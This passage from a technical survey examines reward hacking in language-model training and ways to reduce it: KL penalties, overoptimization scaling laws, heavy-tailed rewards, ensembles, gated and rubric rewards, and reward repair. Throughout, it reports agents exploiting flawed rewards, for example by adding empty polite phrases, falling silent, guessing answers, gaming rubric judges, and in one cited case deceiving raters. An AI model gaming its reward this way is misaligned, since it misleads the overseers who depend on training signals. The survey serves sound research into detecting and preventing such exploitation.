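- *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits and another to recognize them from the reward model's internal representations.

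A detector of the second kind learns from the exploits that its partner finds, so a new kind could still escape it.

### When more politeness is welcome

Any of these methods can raise a false alarm. A developer who trains a curt agent to be polite should expect more polite phrases, and perhaps replies that look unusual compared with the starting model's. When OpenAI searched for other creature names that had become more common along with "goblin", it found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

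Alarms that try to predict exploitation are especially error-prone. Abahana trained a simple model on signals such as earlier scores, length and repetition to predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next checkpoint. It caught 79 percent of the cases, but only 17 percent of its warnings were correct. Its test cases also came from the same prompts and training runs as its training cases, so it might do worse on a new run.

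Taking context into account can reduce false alarms. A goodbye is appropriate when the user is leaving, so developers could count only farewells to users who have given no sign of ending the conversation. This takes more work than searching for "bye", but an AI judge could do it.

Developers can also give the insertion test to human raters. If the reward model predicts that 60 percent of people would prefer an answer with a polite opener, raters can compare the same pairs of answers. About 200 comparisons are enough to distinguish a real preference of 60 percent from no preference. If raters are indifferent, the reward model is wrong about the opener. If they prefer it, it may still annoy them by the fifth reply, so raters should also compare whole conversations. A delivery company can also check whether the more polite agent still locates as many parcels.

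## Does keeping an agent close to its starting model prevent exploitation?

Developers usually limit how far training can move an agent from its starting model by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty works well against gibberish, which the starting model would almost never write, but much less well against habits the starting model already has, such as polite openers. In one 2026 study, agents trained against a reward model or an AI judge did better with the penalty than without it. In another, none of the penalty weights tested prevented exploitation.

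### The best policy under a penalty

With the penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Here r is the reward for reply y in conversation x, π₀ is the starting model's policy and β is the weight of the penalty. A larger β keeps the agent closer to the starting model, so this β is the inverse of the one in Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy.

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the agent's replies, so the objective equals

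−β·E_π[log(π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x)·e^(r/β)))].

The denominator π₀·e^(r/β) becomes a proper set of probabilities once it is divided by its total, Z. This gives a new policy,

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z,

and the objective turns into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Real training only approximates π*.

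Suppose that 5 percent of the starting model's replies begin with a polite opener, which earns 1 extra point but helps nobody. The formula multiplies the odds of an opener by e^(1/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Replies with the opener | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 74% | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | over 99.9% | 2.99 |

The divergence is largest when the agent uses the opener every time, where it reaches log 20, or about 3.0. At β = 0.1, the penalty is therefore at most 0.3 points for a habit that raises the agent's average reward by 0.95.

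Now suppose 5 percent of the starting model's replies include an estimated delivery time, which customers want and which also earns 1 extra point. The share of replies with a delivery time grows exactly as much as the share with the opener, because the formula includes the reward but not the intended quality. A β high enough to keep the opener rare also keeps delivery times rare.

When two replies earn the same reward, the penalty preserves their starting proportions. In the earlier parcel example, the starting model sent a helpful, polite reply 60 percent of the time, an empty courteous one 10 percent and a bare refusal 30 percent. If both polite replies contain four polite words, the ratio between them stays at six to one while training removes the refusals, and the agent ends up helpful about 86 percent of the time. If the starting model had written six empty replies for every helpful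 one, the trained agent would have been helpful only 14 percent of the time.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines automatically checked tasks in which a flawed check accepts both good and bad answers. In one experiment, training had reduced the share of bad answers among those accepted. Raising β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.3 brought back the starting model's proportions of good and bad answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

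### Cheap protection for fluent language

The formula also shows why the penalty is good at keeping language fluent. If the starting model writes a certain garbled reply once in a million times, and that reply earns 1 extra point, its share at β = 0.25 rises to only about 0.005 percent. The polite opener reaches 74 percent for the same reward. But the protection fails if the garbled reply earns much more. With 5 extra points, its share would be 99.8 percent.

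KL-control prevented exploitation in the early chatbot experiments with offline learning. More recently, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared training with a KL penalty to training with an objective that encourages variety but does not refer to the starting model. Agents trained with the variety objective were prone to overoptimization, while well-tuned training with the KL penalty remained stable. Divergence from the starting model was an unreliable warning sign of overoptimization. Without the penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at distances where a smaller and a larger model had not collapsed.

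The penalty also requires no new human ratings or extra training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers can estimate it from the log-probabilities that the agent and the starting model give to each token, which means running the starting model on each reply.

Some other measures of distance would protect less than KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under such a limit, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if a perfectly trustworthy starting model would never take them. With a finite KL divergence, anything impossible under the starting model stays impossible.

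### Proxy score and quality at increasing distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as an agent moves away from its starting model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labeled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then trained GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, to get higher scores from the smaller reward models.

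The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The score is back at its starting level at d = e^(a/b), which corresponds to about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

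Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the peak was higher and came at a greater divergence. Making the agent larger had little effect on where the peak occurred. A 6-billion-parameter agent gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting model, agents trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but the same gold scores. The penalty only made agents settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping training early would have. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already slows drift by limiting the size of each update.

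If the penalty acts like early stopping, developers could instead stop training when quality peaks, but they need a second measure of quality to find that point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule prevented every decline in true reward, but it often stopped training too soon and lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

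*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train the agent directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. The formula's constants have to be measured anew for each setup, though. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but didn't find a law for its effect. The newer paper models the amount of data separately from how far the agent moves from its starting model, since a reward based on more data should remain reliable at greater distances.

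### Mixed results from 2026

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the KL penalty with no penalty and with their own alternative. They used Qwen 2.5 models, which are small by current standards. The table's reward-model rows show how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred the agent's reply to a reference reply. The other rows show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

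| Source of reward, model size | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
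| Rule-based check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty helped whenever a model gave the reward. It helped most with the 1.5-billion-parameter agent and an AI judge, where accuracy fell to 1.9 percent without it. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty made no difference or reduced accuracy. Consistent with this, Ackermann and colleagues report that several recent training recipes have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards. Conversational agents seldom have such a rule, so the first four rows are more relevant to them.

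Gradient regularization, which does not tie the agent to the starting model, did best in every row. It discourages the agent from settling where a small change in its parameters would change the reward sharply, on the theory that exploits often depend on precise parameter values. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favor an exploit whose reward barely changes when the parameters shift. A polite opener that adds a little reward in any conversation might be one.

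They also tested a variant of the KL penalty that periodically resets the reference model, initially the starting model, to the current agent. According to the formula for π*, doing this for i rounds should give the same policy as a single penalty with weight β/i. But a 1-billion-parameter summarizing model beat the reference summaries 78.1 percent of the time with these resets and 62.2 percent with a fixed penalty, and lowering β did not close the gap. The result therefore also depends on the course of training, which the formula does not describe.

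Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found no benefit from penalizing agents for moving away from their starting model. They trained AI judges with up to 14 billion parameters to score responses without reasoning first, imitating the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then used these judges to train agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most agents eventually received the top score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Exploitation was similar at penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

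Even the largest of these weights may have been too small. The algorithm, GRPO, divides rewards by their spread within each group of replies, so by the formula, a weight of 0.1 would let a reply's odds grow roughly 22,000-fold for an advantage of one standard deviation. Liu and colleagues also trained for up to 1,200 steps, whereas Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best weight and stopped their reward-model runs early. If the penalty mainly delays exploitation, it will seem more effective in shorter runs.

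### A teacher that stopped talking

A dialogue agent can exploit its reward while straying especially little from its starting model, because language models tend to continue any pattern the conversation has established. Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this with Mixtral, an open model much weaker than current ones. Mixtral played a student, and an agent based on it played the teacher. After each student message, a classifier gave the agent a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive the message sounded.

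Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started to improve. Pang and colleagues also describe the penalty's weight as hard to tune. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a fixed KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when natural logarithms are used.

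With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, and the agent received 0.5 points for each empty exchange. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred this agent's conversations to the starting model's only 11.3 percent of the time. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still preferred its conversations only 15.3 percent of the time.

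Most of the penalty for departing from the starting model came from the first few silences. After those, the starting model gave a high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no penalty. The penalty for polite openers could shrink in the same way, since a starting model given three replies that begin with thanks will probably begin the fourth with thanks too.

With the same total divergence budget, the agent was silent about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats, and more often when it was 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence for a conversation, because behavior can change completely even when the average per token is low.

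### When a few replies earn enormous rewards

The penalty can fail completely if the reward has extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. They call the reward heavy-tailed if very high values become rare only slowly among the starting model's replies, meaning that the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Otherwise, the reward is light-tailed.

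Suppose the starting model's chance of writing a reply worth more than t points is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, or e^(−t), which is a light one. An agent can raise its average reward by about 10 points or more by making such replies slightly more common:

| Reward exceeded | New share of such replies | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
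| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the agent can achieve the same gain in average reward with less and less change from the starting model by favoring rarer replies with more extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues prove that an agent can then reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If the extreme rewards come from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such an agent may be no better than the starting model.

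They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the best policy's quality grow without bound. Independence, which the failure result does not require, is the doubtful assumption. If raters like long answers, for example, their errors depend on the reply's style, which also affects quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. Using the best text they found in 1 percent of replies would have moved the agent about 13 nats of KL divergence from its starting model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore suspect that the falling curves reported by Gao and colleagues arose because error and quality were dependent, rather than because of heavy tails.

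Even with a heavy-tailed reward, training might not find the bad policies. A reward with an upper limit, such as a politeness classifier's score that cannot exceed 1, rules out the catastrophe, but agents can still exploit it in ordinary ways. For rewards without a limit, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability, prevents unlimited growth in reward under certain assumptions about the tails.

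### A steeper penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a related measure, the chi-squared divergence. For single replies it is

χ² = E_π[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability after training and its probability before, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If training raises a reply's probability from one in a million to 1 percent, the ratio is 10,000. That reply then adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

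The advantage of chi-squared is a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the starting model's replies. Let ΔP and ΔQ be the gains in proxy and true reward, each divided by its standard deviation over those replies. Then

ΔQ ≥ (ΔP − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ.

In the parcel example with three replies, ρ is about 0.8. An agent that drops the refusals but keeps the six-to-one mix of polite replies has a χ² of 0.43, and the formula guarantees that usefulness rises from 0.6 to at least 0.76. Actual usefulness is 0.86. An agent that sends only the empty courteous reply earns the same proxy reward, but its χ² is 9 and the formula guarantees nothing. To use the guarantee, developers must estimate ρ by having people judge a sample of the starting model's replies.

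Laidlaw and colleagues tested KL and chi-squared penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, training reached 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. Using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them, and their difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

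The difference could be larger in long conversations, where Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations an agent reaches as well as its choices in each one. The share of messages containing "bye" from Meta's heart-trained chatbot rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, which alone is a divergence of only about 0.02 nats per message. But if farewells occurred independently, the chance of at least one in 20 messages would rise from 13 to 43 percent. In a simulation of insulin treatment, where small changes in dosage also add up, penalties on the situations reached improved on the starting policy, but penalties on individual choices did not. Penalizing situations requires training a second network to estimate the divergence, so it takes more computation than the ordinary KL penalty, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test it on conversations.

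## Can the reward itself be repaired?

A KL penalty limits how far an agent can follow a flawed reward, but it leaves the flaws in place. Developers can also change the reward itself by training a reward model to ignore a surface feature, combining several rewards, scoring replies against written criteria, or correcting the reward during training. These methods have all reduced exploitation in some experiments, but any of them can fail. How rewards are combined makes one of the largest differences. In a 2026 experiment, adding a reward for brevity to a reward for correct answers ruined a model's performance in mathematics, while rewarding brevity only in correct answers did little harm.

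### A separate score for length

An ordinary reward model gives each reply one score. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model that gives two, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. Their sum has to predict which reply people preferred:

p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ(r_Q(y⁺) + r_L(y⁺) − r_Q(y⁻) − r_L(y⁻)).

Training also minimizes

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where L is a reply's number of tokens and ρ is the correlation across a batch of replies. This expression reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is unrelated to length and the length score follows it perfectly. The length score thus absorbs the raters' preference for long replies. Developers then discard it and train the agent on r_Q alone.

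The experiments used Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model much weaker than current ones. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. At similar average lengths, eight college students preferred agents trained with the separate scores to agents trained on an ordinary reward minus a penalty for length.

Some length bias remained: the new reward model agreed with people 82.4 percent of the time when they had preferred the longer reply, but only 45.4 percent of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The latter figure was up from 39.3 percent for the ordinary model but still worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the training removes the correlation with length across replies to many different prompts, whereas raters compare two replies to the same prompt.

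Removing a feature completely can also go too far. The delivery company from the earlier example values the first four polite words in a reply. If a developer removed the count of polite words instead of length, the quality score would be unrelated to politeness and would not reward those words.

### Adding a feature to the losing reply

Developers can instead change the data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges 39.4 percent of the time.

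The correction started with existing preference pairs in which neither reply had the feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected reply, and the reward model was then trained on the original preferred reply and the altered one. This taught it that the feature does not make a worse reply preferable. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench barely changed.

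Disagreement between the reward models and people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The rise for sycophancy occurred because the reward models had already favored sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs made them favor such answers even less. A developer who thinks people are too fond of flattery might welcome this change.

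Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train an agent with the corrected reward models, so their study does not show how much exploitation the correction would prevent.

Both remedies require someone to name the feature in advance. *ODIN* needs a measurement of that feature to use in place of L, because a model cannot reliably separate quality from an unspecified nuisance without supervision or built-in assumptions. Bharadwaj and colleagues had to tell GPT-4o what to add. Meta's team had controlled for length before training on hearts, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye instead. Nobody at OpenAI would have thought to include goblins in a list of features to control for. Inserting phrases into fixed answers can show which named features a reward model overvalues. InfoRM's bottleneck needs no list, but it may keep a shortcut that predicts people's choices well.

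### Several reward models at once

Another approach is to train an ensemble, several reward models that start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. The agent's reward is the average of their scores or, more cautiously, the lowest. Suppose three models score three replies about the missing parcel:

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
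| Traces the parcel | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Garbled text | −1.0 | 3.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Empty courtesies | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Model B happens to overrate the garbled text, and taking the lowest score removes that error. But all three models overrate the empty courtesies, perhaps because they learned from the same raters, so that reply still ranks first. In the Sudoku experiment, the 500 wrong labels would probably have caused errors in every member of an ensemble trained on them.

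According to *ODIN*, Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining exploitation to errors that the models share. They say the same of a variant that needs less compute because it averages the models' parameters to make a single reward model.

### Stopping at the useful limit

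Developers who care about several qualities often give each its own reward and add them using fixed weights. Choosing the weights is difficult. In Meta's experiment with hearts, even the lower weight made farewells more common. A reward may also become a bad guide above some level.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to stop each reward at the level beyond which quality starts to fall. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its wording matched the real next line. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To estimate quality, they used other automatic measures of wording and variety instead of human ratings. When they trained the model on either reward alone,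 this estimate rose and then fell.

They call the reward level at the peak the proxy point. The two rewards were correlated, so the best pair of levels differed from the two separate peaks. Their most successful method then looked for the policy that solves

minimize KL(π‖π₀), subject to v_i(π) = θ_i for each reward i,

where v_i is the policy's average reward and θ_i is the proxy point. The algorithm adjusts the weight of each reward as training proceeds. The weight rises while the average is below its target and falls once the average is above it. It can even become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down.

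This method gave better results than even fixed weights tuned over ten runs, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long as planned. But setting the targets 10 percent too high or too low made the results worse, and finding them also took ten runs. A search that adjusted the targets during training needed only one run, twice the usual length. Either way, developers need occasional access to a trusted measure of quality.

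The constraint also applies only to averages. A delivery company could set a target of four polite words per reply, but an agent could meet it by writing eight in empty replies and none in helpful ones.

### Sums and gates

A gate ties the two qualities together within each reply. The agent earns credit for politeness only if the reply first passes a test of helpfulness. The table compares a gate with two weighted sums for the replies from the original parcel example:

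| | Tracing reply | Empty courteous reply |
|---|---|---|
| Locates the parcel | 1 | 0 |
| Polite words | 1 | 4 |
| Sum, with 0.5 points per polite word | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Sum, with 0.1 points per polite word | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Gate, with 0.5 points per polite word if the parcel is located | 1.5 | 0 |

The empty reply scores highest under the first sum. The lower weight corrects the order, but it fails when the agent cannot trace the parcel. Suppose GRPO samples four replies, none of which locates the parcel. One contains four polite words and the others contain none, so the rewards are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average and usually divides by the standard deviation, which gives the polite reply an advantage of about 1.73. With 0.5 points per word, the rewards would be 2, 0, 0 and 0, but the advantage would still be 1.73 because the normalization cancels the weight. With the gate, all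 four replies earn 0 and the agent learns nothing from them.

Li and colleagues identified this problem and tested it in mathematics. They gave one point for a correct answer and one for a response shorter than 200 tokens. The gated reward was

r = c·(1 + b)/2,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and b is 1 for a brief one. A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

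| Reward | Problems solved in four tries | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| One point only if both correct and brief | 21.9% | 9 |
| Constrained method adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues | 22.2% | 9 |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 |

With every reward combination except the gate, the model stopped working through the problems and guessed in about nine tokens. The rule that required answers to be both correct and short probably failed because it gave no reward for a long correct answer, so lucky guesses became the easiest way to earn reward. A gate has to keep rewarding success at the main task even when the secondary quality is missing.

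In another test, the secondary reward was deliberately flawed so that it rewarded any negative answer. With a weight of 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6 percent of the problems, but a smaller model fell to 4.0 percent. The smaller model eventually collapsed at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed the collapse.

Two other sources support strict gates. *H²R* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 45.7 percent accuracy when only correct answers could earn points for their reasoning. Accuracy fell to 41.3 percent with a softer gate and 39.1 percent with none. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that a weighted combination of rewards allowed hacking, which stopped when only correct answers could earn rewards for desired behaviors. It also warns that if almost no reply passes the gate, the agent has nothing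 to learn from. In that case, developers can start with easier tasks, give partial credit or first train the model on good examples.

Gates are harder to use in conversation. A program can check whether a reply gives a parcel's true location, but only a person or another model can judge whether it comforted someone. If a reward model controls the gate, the agent may first learn to exploit that model's errors. The gate in the parcel example also doesn't limit the politeness score, so a reply that traces the parcel and includes forty polite words would earn 21 points. Capping the politeness score would fix that.

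Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose which reward should control the gate: train briefly on each reward alone, then pick the one that moves the model least from its starting point. They reason that exploits usually require unusual behavior. This method chose the correctness reward in every test. It might choose the wrong reward in dialogue, because polite openers are already common in the starting model's replies and an agent can adopt them with little change.

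*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* tests a softer gate that needs no definite answer. The gate reduces the reward when a detector, called the auditor, finds signs of exploitation. Among the highest-scoring replies, genuine replies and exploits originally received nearly the same reward. After gating, genuine replies kept 78 to 82 percent of their reward and exploits kept only 5 to 7 percent. A moderate gate worked best against sycophancy and excessive length, while a more severe one began to suppress genuine replies too.

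### Scoring by written criteria

A rubric breaks quality into written criteria. An AI judge decides whether a reply meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = Σ_k w_k·g_k / Σ_k w_k.

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the missing parcel might give two points for the parcel's location, two for a delivery date and one for an apology. A reply that only apologizes would earn 0.2.

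Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but agents still exploit them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table shows the share that all three rejected:

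| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% during training | 63% → 75% during training |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The judges made similar mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to replies that met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or discussed a related topic instead of the specific point.

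Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the agent write replies with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those replies were with the rubric and without it. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the agent learns to follow the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising.

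The stronger judge solved only part of the problem because the rubrics were incomplete. After a model was trained with this judge on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the starting model's for 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model's answers for 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

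A likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way it can go wrong. In conversation, a criterion such as "acknowledges the customer's frustration" would have the same problem, because the agent can satisfy it in every reply by adding one sentence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity as typical exploits.

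Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends checking criteria with a program where possible and showing the judge only the context it needs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the agent cannot rely on a template that satisfies them all. However, if all criteria have equal weight and the same chance of being hidden, a reply's average reward stays the same, so an exploit that satisfies most criteria still earns a high reward. Li and colleagues trained a model with this method, combining a reward for correctness with secondary rewards for brevity and negative answers. The model exploited both secondary rewards and lost much of its accuracy.

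### Criteria that follow the conversation

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, which warned against rubrics that always favor comfort, presents CARE, a method that writes a new rubric for every turn. An 8-billion-parameter model reads the conversation, divides the weight among three kinds of support, and writes specific criteria for each: understanding the user's situation, validating their feelings, and helping them move forward. The same rubric applies to all candidate replies for that turn.

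The rubric writer learned from 1,500 example rubrics and then from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. After the second stage, its rubrics gave most weight to feelings early in a conversation and shifted toward understanding around the eighth turn.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with simulated users and tested which parts of the method mattered. The scores are out of 100 on a test of emotional support with simulated users:

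| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.1 |
| One overall score from a reward model | 22.9 |
| Changing weights, fixed criteria | 41.6 |
| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.2 |
| Changing weights and criteria | 91.4 |

Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds also preferred CARE's replies. They chose the best of three replies to the same conversation without knowing which agent had written each. They chose CARE's reply 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 23.9 percent for the agent trained with MICA and 24.6 percent for the one trained with the method from *RLVER*.

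The automatic scores deserve more caution because they vary widely with the judge. On EMPA, the same CARE agent scored 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. A smaller DeepSeek model had supplied the scores during training, so the agent may have learned to produce replies that DeepSeek models score highly. It still outscored the earlier methods with all three judges. The rubrics are also imperfect. On 166 held-out pairs, they favored the reply people had preferred 59.4 percent of the time and the other reply 29.1 percent of the time. Training lasted only 100 steps, which may have been too short for the agent to find and exploit those errors.

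MICA's reward for progress between turns adapts to the conversation differently. It uses the same three kinds of support. If x, y and z are the user's remaining needs of each kind, the distance from a fully supported state and the reward are

φ = √(x² + y² + z²) and r_t = φ_(t−1) − φ_t.

Before discounting, the rewards for a whole conversation add up to φ₀ − φ_T, the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. An agent gets no extra reward for upsetting a user and then repairing the damage, or for prolonging the conversation without progress. The per-turn reward that Wan and colleagues tried had encouraged agents to prolong conversations in this way.

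But an AI judge estimates the needs, so an agent could still learn to create the appearance of progress. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with three different judges, and the agents' scores on EMPA differed by at most 2.7 points. The gains are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, although the judges may share preferences. The small gain on EQ-Bench is still a better reason for doubt. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points on that benchmark, compared with 42.5 on EMPA.

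### Updating the reward during training

All of these rewards can become outdated as the agent learns to write replies that nobody anticipated. One solution is to pause training, have people compare the agent's latest replies, retrain the reward model on the results and then continue. *ODIN* describes this procedure and traces it to work from 2019. If the agent has started saying goodbye too early, the new comparisons will include examples of this, and raters can mark them down even if nobody predicted the problem.

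The method takes a lot of work because developers must repeat it each time the agent finds a new exploit. It also depends on the raters noticing the exploit. Wen and colleagues' raters judged answers less accurately after the models were trained, so fresh labels from them could have reinforced the deception. Updates take much less work when they need no human judgment, as with the regularly retrained classifier that Gul and colleagues used.

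Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to get more from each label by keeping the original reward and learning only a correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g.

Each round has three steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Have people compare its behavior with that of a reference agent, such as an older version.
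3. Adjust g to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

In the parcel example, the count of polite words favors the courteous reply by 4 to 1, but a person prefers the tracing reply. The correction could add 4 points to the tracing reply, for scores of 5 and 4, or subtract 4 from the courteous one, for scores of 1 and 0. Both fit the person's choice equally well. The method favors subtracting, because exploitation usually involves behavior that the reward overvalues, and adding points might reward other faults of the reference agent. It does this by minimizing

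L_pref + λ₁·(average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs the original reward ranked correctly) + λ₂·(average of g(τ⁺)² over the other pairs).

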